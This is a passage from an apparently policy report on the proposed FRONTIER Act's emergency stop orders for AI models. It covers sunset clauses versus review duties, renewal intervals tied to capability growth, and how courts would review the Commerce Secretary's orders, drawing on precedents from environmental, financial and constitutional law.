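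Officials have a reason to put off deciding whether to lift a halt on a model, because whoever lifts it will get the blame if the model turns out to be dangerous. A fixed date makes that decision harder to avoid.

Numerical thresholds, detailed rules and the statute can all go out of date, as individual orders can. Better training methods can leave a threshold covering the wrong models. Rules may require tests that no longer reveal anything, and the statute may omit a danger that nobody had thought of when Congress passed it. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act sets a different schedule for each.

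| Object of review | Schedule in the FRONTIER Act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A final emergency order | Every 90 days | The order ends |
| Thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending | At least every two years | They stay the same |
| Rules on developers' safety frameworks | At least once a year | They stay the same |
| The Act itself | None, though Congress gets reports on emergency orders twice a year | It stays in force |

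Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, so these intervals may change.

### Sunset clauses and review duties

Under a sunset clause, a restriction ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Under a review duty, an official must reconsider the restriction by a set date, but it continues unless the official changes it. The two work equally well if the official is punctual and honest. If the official is 100 days late, the restriction lapses for that time under a sunset clause but stays in force under a review duty.

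| | Sunset clause: the halt has lapsed | Review duty: the halt continues |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | $1 billion of expected harm | $100 million, well spent |
| The model is harmless | No loss | $100 million wasted |

If the chance of danger is still 20%, the lapse costs $200 million on average and the continued halt costs $100 million, so the review duty does less damage. If the chance has fallen to 5%, the lapse costs only $50 million on average, so the sunset clause does less damage.

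Regulatory capture has similar effects. Under a sunset clause, an official who wants to please the developer can let the restriction expire without writing anything, whereas a review duty would require the official to repeal it and give reasons that a court could check. An official who wants to protect the developer's competitors would prefer a review duty, because the restriction would stay in force until the review was finished. Under a sunset clause, that official would have to sign a new finding for each renewal.

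A sunset clause is better for a severe order against one company, where a mistake would do serious harm and new evidence is likely to arrive soon. For standing safeguards that protect many people and impose little burden, a review duty is better.

### Renewing a stop order

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", in the words of the U.S. House of Representatives text. The rules on publication and notice to Congress are the same as for the original order, and the developer can challenge the renewal in court.

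The bill does not limit the number of renewals. After the longest possible first round of 135 days, three renewals would keep a model off the market for 405 days, which is longer than many models stay on sale. The developer has no right to a new hearing before a renewal, because the hearing procedure covers only provisional orders. It can apply for rescission, but after refusing one application, the Secretary can summarily reject another that doesn't rest largely on new facts.

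No such rule applies to the Secretary. If nobody has run any tests in the meantime, the facts at renewal may be the same as they were 90 days earlier. Congress could require the department to state at each renewal what it has learned since the last one and which test would settle the remaining doubt. It could also raise the evidence threshold after, for example, the second renewal. If a regulator still has only a suspicion after nine months, either it hasn't investigated thoroughly or short tests can't reveal the danger.

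The second explanation will be true for some dangers. Wansley excludes risks that stay latent for decades from his scheme of experiments and moratoria, because no experiment would finish soon enough for the moratorium to be meaningfully temporary. For a chemical that causes cancer after 30 years, a 90-day order would have to be renewed about 120 times, so ordinary rulemaking would be better.

### Thresholds, rules and reports

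Every two years, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to decide whether to raise the bill's thresholds, and would have to publish the decision and its reasons. The thresholds could never fall, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The yearly review of the framework rules is broader, because the Under Secretary could tighten or loosen them. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the result of a review that leads to no change, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a careful review from one that never happened. A one-page public statement would fix this.

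The same office would license and supervise the private verifiers and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. With so many duties and no guaranteed staff, the office is likely to miss deadlines.

The Secretary's twice-yearly reports to Congress would list every order issued, renewed or ended, the outcome of each hearing and lawsuit, and any change in the department's methods for measuring danger. The reports would help Congress judge whether the emergency power works, but Congress would not have to act on them.

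California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. Starting in 2027, state officials must also publish annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. If the legislature does not act on the recommendations or summaries, the existing definitions remain in force.

Under the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Between evaluations, the Commission can itself raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations. This power lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Because the power continues if nobody acts, the provision works more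 like a review duty than a sunset clause.

### The record in air quality

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national limits on six common pollutants every five years. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, an independent committee of scientists assesses the evidence, and the agency bases each limit only on health and welfare, not cost. This review is probably the best-known periodic review in American safety law, but the EPA has been late from the start. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the agency had reviewed and updated only one of the six limits by the first deadline, at the end of 1980.

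The table uses the dates of the last reviews in Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's account from April.

| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 |
| Fine particles (soot) | 2024 | 2029 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue. Delay can leave a weak limit in place for decades. The EPA set its limit on lead in the air in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it acted under a court order and cut the limit by 90%.

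The EPA has also missed other deadlines in the same law. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2000) counted 247 requirements from the 1990 amendments that were due before the end of February 2000 and that the EPA had met. The agency had met 198 of them (80%) late. The amendments also required the EPA to assess the remaining risk within eight years of setting each emission standard for toxic pollutants. GAO (2005) found that 19 of these assessments were past the eight-year deadline. The agency had completed its first in March 2005.

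A review deadline can be useful even when the EPA misses it, because a judge can order the agency to finish by a certain date. Environmental groups have often sued to get such orders, but they do so only when they expect to like the result. Jenner & Block notes that nobody was suing over the five overdue reviews in April 2026, because the groups feared what the Trump administration would decide. Guillén (2026) reports in *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump’s successor* that a court order gave the EPA until November 2028 to update one major rule, and that environmental groups agreed to a postponement. A review duty that depends on outsiders to enforce it can lapse in practice if they distrust the reviewer.

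The soot standard shows the advantage of a review duty over automatic expiry. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. After the change of administration, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own standard. The court upheld it in June 2026, and the next month another judge gave the EPA until February 6, 2027 to identify the areas that violate it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). If the standard had carried a two-year sunset clause, the EPA could have let it expire without going to court.

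Some lawmakers think the reviews come too often. The CLEAR Act would lengthen the interval from five years to ten, according to BillTrack50, and a House committee approved it by 27 votes to 23 in January (Ripon Advance, *Carter's CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*, 2026). Its supporters have a point, since states need years to carry out each new standard and factory owners don't want to replace filters they have just installed. But a ten-year interval would give the EPA less reason to hurry, and a review that came five years late would leave a limit unexamined for 15 years.

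A review schedule alone doesn't produce new knowledge. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American programmes that regularly revise their rules and arrange the research the next revision needs. They found only a few, including those for air-quality standards and aviation safety. Even the air-quality programme was slow to connect its research to its revisions. GAO found that the EPA had matched the open scientific questions with planned research for only one of the programme's six pollutants.

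### Fifteen years for pesticides

In 1996 Congress told the EPA to review every registered pesticide about every 15 years. The first round covered 726 pesticides or groups of related pesticides and was due by October 2022. By then the agency had reached a decision on roughly four-fifths of them, but many of those decisions were interim and left questions about endangered species for later. Congress moved the deadline to October 2026.

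A pesticide stays on sale by default while the EPA reviews it. During one of these reviews, the manufacturer of DCPA submitted the thyroid study nine years after the agency requested it. An expiry date on the registration would have given the manufacturer a strong reason to finish the study sooner.

Under European law, approvals of pesticide ingredients expire, usually after 10 or 15 years. But if a review is late through no fault of the manufacturer, the Commission extends the approval. It did so for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022, then renewed the approval for ten years in 2023. An expiry date creates less pressure when everyone expects an extension, but it still gives the manufacturer a reason to submit its own work on time.

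### Laws that expire

Legislatures have often granted strong powers quickly and promised to review them later. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. Parliament repeatedly renewed or re-enacted it for over 25 years, until a permanent law replaced it. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

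Routine renewal can also serve lobbyists. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that expiry dates in tax law help politicians raise money, because the companies that benefit have to lobby for each extension. Regular renewal of an emergency power would give AI companies the same opportunity to lobby, whether to weaken the power or to keep it for use against their rivals.

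Laws sometimes expire for poor reasons. In 2006 Congress set up a temporary programme to protect dangerous chemical plants from terrorists, and it later extended the programme several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator blocked a quick Senate vote and the programme lapsed. Hardly anyone in Congress had argued that the danger was over, yet the government could no longer require about 3,200 high-risk plants to follow their security plans. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were helping to delay the long-term renewal of another law, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules.

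Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), argues that legislatures should normally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk. They know little at first, and an expiry date limits the harm from a mistake and gives them a reason to gather information. This is a good argument for making a law temporary if it restricts people directly, but it is weaker for a law like the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, which places almost no burden on anyone until the Secretary uses it and already makes each order expire. If such a law lapsed because of a dispute in the Senate, the government would have to rely on export-control letters again.

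A milder arrangement would keep Congress involved without this danger. An independent body could report on the statute every three years, and Congress would be guaranteed a vote on its recommendations. If Congress also wanted an expiry date, it could apply only to the harshest powers, while incident reporting and testing continued.

An expiry date makes more sense for a provision that takes power away from someone else. Roll Call describes a June draft of a federal AI bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for only three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their power back. The override in the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so states would have to persuade Congress to repeal it even if the federal rules had failed.

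### How often to review AI rules

Five-year and fifteen-year reviews suit substances that don't change. Lead is as poisonous as it was in 1978, and only the knowledge about it has improved. With AI, both the models and the knowledge about them change. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that their time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that pace held, it would double about 17 times between five-year reviews.

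| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| One year | 10 times |
| Two years | 100 times |
| Five years | 100,000 times |

The last row is a reason to distrust long extrapolations and should not be read as a forecast. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a model that can do ten times as much programming is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. But even if dangerous abilities grew at half this pace, a threshold that the Under Secretary reviewed every two years could be badly wrong for most of the time between reviews.

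If a regulator wants abilities to grow by no more than a factor *k* between reviews, and they double every *d* months, the interval should be at most

*d* × log₂ *k*

With *d* at 3.6 months, a regulator that could tolerate a doubling would need a review every 3.6 months, and one that could tolerate a fourfold increase would need one about every seven months. A full rulemaking can easily take longer than that. If a regulator prepared a new AI rule with the EPA's level of care, the rule would describe models that were no longer in use by the time it was issued.

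Every three months, officials could do a quick check, comparing new test results with a short published list of assumptions, such as "no model below the threshold can guide a novice through making a toxin". They would open a full review only if an assumption had failed. Financial regulators do something similar when they re-evaluate systemically important firms each year.

A formula could also update a threshold automatically. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study adaptive regulation, distinguish this from adjustment at an official's discretion. Congress could, for example, tie the computing threshold to a published measure of training efficiency. A captured or overworked official could not delay the change, but a bad formula would keep producing bad thresholds until Congress replaced it.

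### Events that trigger a review

A legislature can name events that start a review instead of setting a date. In *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave suggest that policymakers choose in advance which facts to watch (signposts) and which values of those facts should lead to action (triggers). For AI, the regulator could start a review whenever the longest time horizon had doubled since the last review. At the pace METR reports, that would happen about every 3.6 months. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, reviews would become annual without anyone having to amend the law.

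Other useful triggers would be a serious incident, a test result above a set level, the publication of a powerful model's weights, or a cheap new training method. The FRONTIER Act's conditions for rescission already provide triggers for lifting an order, but the Act has fewer triggers for tightening the rules. A loss of control at one company would lead to an incident report, but would not oblige the Under Secretary to consider whether the framework rules for every company were still adequate.

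The law should require a review at a fixed date or after a listed event, whichever comes first. The fixed date is needed because an event can trigger a review only if someone notices and reports it, and the people who know first may prefer to avoid a review. Officials can also deny that the event has happened, as the EPA did with formaldehyde in 1982, whereas a date is much harder to dispute. And a danger that grows by 5% a month may never produce an event that anyone would recognise.

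The statute should also say how much procedure an early review needs. In 2020 the EPA decided to keep its old soot limit, but it then reopened the question and tightened the limit in 2024, before the next review was due. The D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to the change, and in August 2026 business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take up the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) that the agency "bypassed the review process required by Congress". A regulator that expects two years of litigation whenever it acts early will be tempted to wait for the scheduled date, even when the evidence has changed.

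## How courts review the regulator's decision

A company that loses its main product to a stop order will probably sue. The judge then has to decide how far to trust the regulator about a disaster that hasn't happened. American judges interpret statutes for themselves, but they are much more reluctant to question an agency's interpretation of test results or its forecast of what could go wrong. The result therefore often depends on whether the judge thinks the dispute is about the wording of the law or about the danger.

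### What a judge asks

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Officials expected about 60% of the cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to fit almost all new cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, under a new president, then cancelled the requirement because it could no longer predict a large increase in the number of people wearing belts.

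The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 1983, in a case known as *State Farm*. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. Its decision normally fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by its expertise. The judge may not substitute a different policy, supply better reasons for a weak decision, or accept reasons that the government's lawyers thought of later.

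The agency lost mainly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone, an option that "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed. It had also cited "substantial uncertainty" about whether people would keep the belts attached. The Court accepted that an agency may act on serious uncertainty, but only if it explains the available evidence. The Court also generally expected an agency to justify acting before looking for more evidence. A regulator halting a dangerous product can often do so easily, by pointing out that the product would be on sale before any test could finish.

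The same standard applies to an official who removes a safety measure. Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits. The majority still required reasons, so a court could also overturn a Commerce Secretary's decision to cancel a predecessor's stop order without explanation, if anyone had the right to sue.

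Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, warns that the Court could weaken this test. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't define "arbitrary" or "capricious". When Congress passed it in 1946, the Supreme Court had last applied those words in 1935, when it upheld an agency's action merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Justices who care most about the original text could return to that standard. Pierce hopes they won't, and the Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position as recently as 2025.

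He also notes that the Act does not apply to the President, because the President is not an agency. If Congress gave a stop power to the President, a developer might be unable to challenge an order as unreasoned. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by giving the power to the Secretary of Commerce.

### Predictions at the edge of science

The Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) eighteen days before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its power plant licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak. Nobody had built a permanent storage site for such waste, so the assumption could not be checked against experience. The Court upheld it without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at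 its most deferential".

The Commission had admitted the uncertainties and offset its optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere, such as that radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Even so, the judges had let it assume that a danger would not arise. Deference therefore helps a complacent regulator as much as a cautious one. The United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power stations, so the Commission's prediction remains untested.

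The Court returned to the subject in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court thought the board should also have studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told judges to give agencies broad latitude in deciding how far to trace indirect effects, and repeated that courts should defer most to agencies' predictions and scientific judgments.

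This helps a regulator that has to describe a long chain of events leading from a model to a disaster. However, the environmental law in that case requires agencies to study harm, not to prevent it. A developer could reasonably argue that judges should more closely review an order that takes a product off the market.

### What the statute means

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice. Herring fishing companies had objected to paying for government observers on their boats, a charge the fisheries statute did not clearly authorise. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view informative. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define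 a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The judge then works out the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must first identify the grant of power, define its breadth and decide whether the agency stayed within it. Only then can the court ask whether the decision was arbitrary. An order against a model that the statute does not cover will therefore fail, however strong the evidence.

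Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must also point to clear authority from Congress. Several of the cases have involved emergencies. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed to slow COVID-19. The agency had relied on a 1944 law that lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In January 2022 the Court blocked an emergency workplace rule that would have required about 84 million people to get vaccinated or take regular tests.

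In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency law letting the President "regulate" imports does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The ruling would have been a problem for the Commerce Department if the customer's lawsuit over Fable 5 had continued, because the department had stretched export law to cover the use of a cloud service. The department could have answered that the lawsuit was about foreign intelligence, and the dissenters in the tariff case did think the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

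The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this difficulty because it expressly authorises stop orders. The difficulty might return if a Secretary issued identical orders to every developer at once. The bill deals with particular developers and models, so a court could well doubt that Congress meant it to authorise a general halt to AI development.

### One stop order, taken apart

Suppose the Secretary suspends public access to a model for 90 days. According to the written finding, novices who used the model in a government test got much further towards making a toxin than novices who did not. The Secretary concludes that someone will probably use this help in an attack, and that only a suspension can prevent it. The developer disputes the test result and both conclusions.

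| Part of the dispute | Kind of question | How closely the judge looks |
|---|---|---|
| Is help "publicly available" if a rival's AI model also gives it? | Law | The judge decides afresh |
| Did the novices do better because of the model? | Fact | The judge asks whether the evidence reasonably supports the finding |
| How likely is an attack that kills or injures more than 50 people? | Prediction | The judge defers most |
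| Why suspend access instead of requiring a filter? | Remedy | The judge defers, but expects the Secretary to have considered the filter |

The Secretary is most at risk on the legal question. If the judge decides that a rival's model counts as a public source, the order is invalid, however good the test was. On the facts, the developer's best hope is to find something that officials ignored, such as a second test with a different result. It is unlikely to defeat the prediction by offering a lower estimate if the Secretary has explained each step from the toxin to the attack.

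*State Farm* is most relevant to the Secretary's choice of remedy. The Court did not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative, but it faulted the agency for not considering an airbag requirement, since airbags were already one of the two options in the existing rule. The FRONTIER Act likewise lists restrictions narrower than a complete halt, so a Secretary who ordered a halt without discussing any of them would make the same mistake.

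Lawyers will argue over which row of the table a dispute belongs in. For example, whether "impending" can describe the risk from a half-trained model is a question of law, but whether that model will have dangerous abilities when training ends is a prediction. The government will present as many issues as it can as predictions, and the developer will present as many as it can as questions of law.

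Congress can settle some of these disputes in advance through the wording of a statute. Under the bill, the Secretary acts "upon finding" that a model presents the risk. The vehicle section of the Clean Air Act gives the head of the EPA more discretion by referring to pollution that "in his judgment" endangers the public. A 1947 law went much further, letting the head of the CIA dismiss employees whenever he should "deem" it necessary or advisable. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts could review those dismissals only for violations of the Constitution. Congress can instead require "substantial evidence", which the judges who struck down the asbestos ban treated as more demanding than the ordinary standard.

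A sensible statute would leave some terms to the courts and let the regulator define others. Judges are well able to decide which companies and activities a law covers, but they have no particular skill in deciding how much help to a novice counts as a "material" contribution. Since *Loper Bright*, that task may fall to them unless the statute delegates it to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act expressly gives the Under Secretary discretion over the computing threshold but not over "material". Extending that discretion to "material" would let the agency set a figure by ordinary rulemaking, after hearing from developers.

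Safety standards would also make orders easier to defend in court. Officials would mostly have to prove that a model failed a standard, which is a question of fact, rather than defend a new prediction for each order. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI draft contains binding federal standards but the revised FRONTIER Act does not.

### Review under the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 bill bars courts from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The developer can then challenge both orders.

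If no final order ever comes, the provisional order can run for its full 45 days and lapse without any court considering whether the Secretary had adequate grounds for it. At $1 million a day, the developer will have lost $45 million. A single order of that length could also spoil a product launch or scare off an investor. Congress could close this gap by allowing a judge to hear a challenge once a provisional order has lasted, for example, two weeks.

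The bill's exception for constitutional claims is narrower than it first appears. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, it covers a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that claimed the Secretary halted its model as punishment for criticising the President would be challenging one use of the power rather than the section itself, so the government could argue that the claim must wait for a final order. Judges would probably resist that argument, because under *Webster* Congress must speak very clearly before it closes the courts to constitutional claims. Congress could easily avoid the argument by adding the words "or any order issued under it".

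Every challenge must go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. A California company therefore couldn't sue at home or look for a judge known to dislike regulators, and judges in different states couldn't issue contradictory orders about the same model. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can.

Filing the lawsuit does not suspend the order. Ordinarily, a judge can suspend an agency's decision while the case proceeds if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also considers the public interest. The bill appears to remove that option, because it lets the court suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under a literal reading, a developer has to win its case before it can get temporary relief.

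The timing of the court's ruling matters because the order is short. If the court rules on day 70 of a 90-day suspension, a developer that wins is spared only the last 20 days. The order may lapse before the judgment, though judges can still decide a case about a brief restriction that is likely to recur.

The bill allows a court that finds a fault in an order to limit the order instead of setting it aside. In other fields, judges sometimes send a decision back to the agency for better reasoning and leave it in force in the meantime, after weighing how serious the fault is against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. That would be the best outcome when an order is badly written but the model is dangerous.

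The bill also prevents anyone from contesting a final order's validity in an enforcement case. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because sellers had already had another way to challenge the controls in court. But a person can also go to prison for breaking a provisional order, and may have had no earlier chance to challenge that order in court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about deported men prosecuted for returning, the Court held that the government could not base a conviction on an administrative order that the defendants had had no real chance to challenge in court. A judge would probably apply that principle to prosecutions for breaking provisional orders, whatever the bill provides.

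### Closing first and hearing later

The Constitution forbids federal, state and city governments to take property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies since at least 1908, when it decided *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago*. City inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the warehouse refused to hand them over. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy such food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound.

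*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended this to a danger that was far from obvious. Federal officials had seized shipments of a vitamin supplement 11 times because they thought the booklet sold with it was misleading. The Court held that the officials needed no hearing before a seizure, and that the company could not ask a judge to review their preliminary decision separately. The bill appears to treat provisional orders in much the same way. But every seizure in *Ewing* led to a court case in which the government had to prove its claim, and a provisional order can take effect and end without one.

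The closest precedent is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A federal law let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power, noting that a mine operator could ask for temporary relief, was entitled to an answer within five days, and could then go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that applies for rescission waits up to 14 days for an answer and cannot challenge a refusal in court while the order is provisional.

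In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed regulators to suspend a bank president without a prior hearing, even though he might wait 90 days for a decision. The bill is faster, since a developer gets its decision by day 40. But a grand jury had already indicted the banker, so an independent body had found probable cause, while a provisional order requires only the Secretary's preliminary view. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court sided with a racehorse trainer whose 15-day suspension could have ended before he got a ruling on it. The bill comes close to the same problem, because a 45-day order could have only five days left when the developer gets its decision.

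Judges in such cases weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far another procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that procedure would burden the government. The power itself would probably survive this test, since preventing a possible mass killing is a stronger reason for haste than preventing the sale of rotten chicken. A small company that a 45-day halt would bankrupt might still win a challenge to how it was treated. Copying the mining law's five-day deadline for an answer and its immediate access to court would add little to the government's burden and make such a defeat much less likely.

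### The power to designate risky financial firms

American financial law has contained a pre-emptive power since 2010, and a court has tested it under the same standard that the FRONTIER Act uses. In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly collapsed after selling protection on mortgage investments, and the government committed up to about $182 billion to its rescue. Its supervisors had not been equipped to see the danger it posed to everyone else. In response, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to create the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision before the company gets into trouble, if its distress "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair.

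The Council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013 and the insurer Prudential that September. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, and MetLife sued.

In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled MetLife's designation. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. When it assessed MetLife, it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences, and it denied that this was a change. In terms of the break-even formula, it had considered the loss but left out the probability. It had also assumed that other firms would suffer serious losses without properly estimating them.

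Collyer also objected that the Council had not considered cost. Congress had told the Council to consider any other risk-related factors it thought "appropriate". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that the same word in the Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider cost before regulating mercury from power stations. Collyer applied that reasoning to the Council, and added that expensive regulation might itself weaken MetLife.

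The Council had a reasonable defence. AIG's collapse had also looked unlikely until shortly before it happened, and a regulator that must first show that a healthy company may fail will rarely act in time. But the Council lost partly because it had promised otherwise in its own guidance. It might well have won on this point if the guidance had set out this reasoning, or if the Council had openly changed its mind and explained why.

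The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018. GE Capital had sold most of its lending business and lost its designation in June 2016, which is how the power was meant to work. The Council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, leaving no designated companies. Only one of the four was released by a court ruling. The other releases owed more to GE Capital's own choices and to officials' reluctance to use the power. In 2019 the Council adopted guidance requiring it to estimate the likelihood of distress and to compare costs with benefits, and in 2023 it removed both requirements.

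The FRONTIER Act creates a similar problem. If an official skipped a step in the Secretary's published methods, the developer could make the same argument MetLife did. But a Secretary who has published no methods does not have to provide a technical assessment, so a cautious government lawyer might advise against publishing methods. Congress could remove this incentive by setting a deadline for publishing them.

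### Manifest error in Europe

EU judges ask whether the Commission made a "manifest error" in a complex scientific assessment, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. They do not redo the science, but they check that the evidence is reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, as in *Pfizer*, the antibiotics case. The test is therefore stricter than its name suggests. EU judges have always interpreted the law for themselves, and *Loper Bright* brought American practice closer to theirs.

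In two judgments on the same day in May 2018, the General Court applied the test to restrictions on insecticides. It upheld the restrictions on three neonicotinoids, which can harm bees. It annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil because the Commission had not assessed what they would cost or what would happen without them. Like the Council in the MetLife case, the Commission lost because it had left out a step, and the court did not have to decide how dangerous fipronil was.

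A developer could use the same arguments against an order under the EU AI Act. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judges suspended it. If the Commission imposed a fine, however, the judges could reconsider the amount in full and raise, lower or cancel it.

### How far judges should defer

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes the strongest argument for deference in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). His argument concerns true uncertainty, in which nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. Suppose a regulator has to decide how often a model may fail a safety test. Limits of one failure in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are both defensible, and no evidence favours either, but having no limit would be worse than both. The regulator has a good reason to set a limit, but a judge who demands a reason for choosing one number over the other is asking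 for something that doesn't exist. Vermeule thinks that even tossing a coin could be rational in such a case.

He would let judges check whether the agency has made a reasonable effort to find out more, but would have them defer to the agency when nobody can know whether further research would help. *State Farm* is compatible with much of this, since the Court accepted decisions made under serious uncertainty as long as the agency explained them.

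Vermeule's argument supports setting a limit better than it supports halting a named company's product. If an official may choose without reasons, a judge can't tell an honest guess from a punishment. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting its arbitrary limit in advance and applying it to every developer.

Courts also have reason to defer because wrongly lifting a halt can do more harm than wrongly keeping one. In the earlier example, a halt costs $1 million a day and a dangerous model causes expected harm of $10 million a day. Lifting a mistaken halt therefore saves $1 million a day, while lifting a justified one causes a net loss of $9 million a day. Suppose the Secretary has halted five models, of which one is dangerous. A judge who reconsidered every case from the beginning would have to be right about each model more than 69% of the time to do better than leaving all five orders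 in place. That would be hard for a judge who may have studied no biology since school, and checking whether the Secretary ignored a test is much easier.

Johnson argues for much closer review, but for decisions in which agencies create the danger themselves. One of his cases is the particle collider with the "comfortable" 1-in-10,000 limit on the risk of destroying the Earth. The laboratory had commissioned that safety report itself, and Johnson found in 2016 that it had since upgraded the machine without a new assessment. The collider ran for about 25 years with no sign of harm, but this is only partly reassuring because the feared process might have taken years or decades to become noticeable.

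His other case is NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft. Critics say the plutonium could cause millions of cancers if a spacecraft broke up in the atmosphere. A smaller accident happened in 1964, when a navigation satellite failed to reach orbit and about a kilogram of plutonium burned up high above the Earth. In 1997 a federal judge in Hawaii refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium. Cassini flew past the Earth safely two years later.

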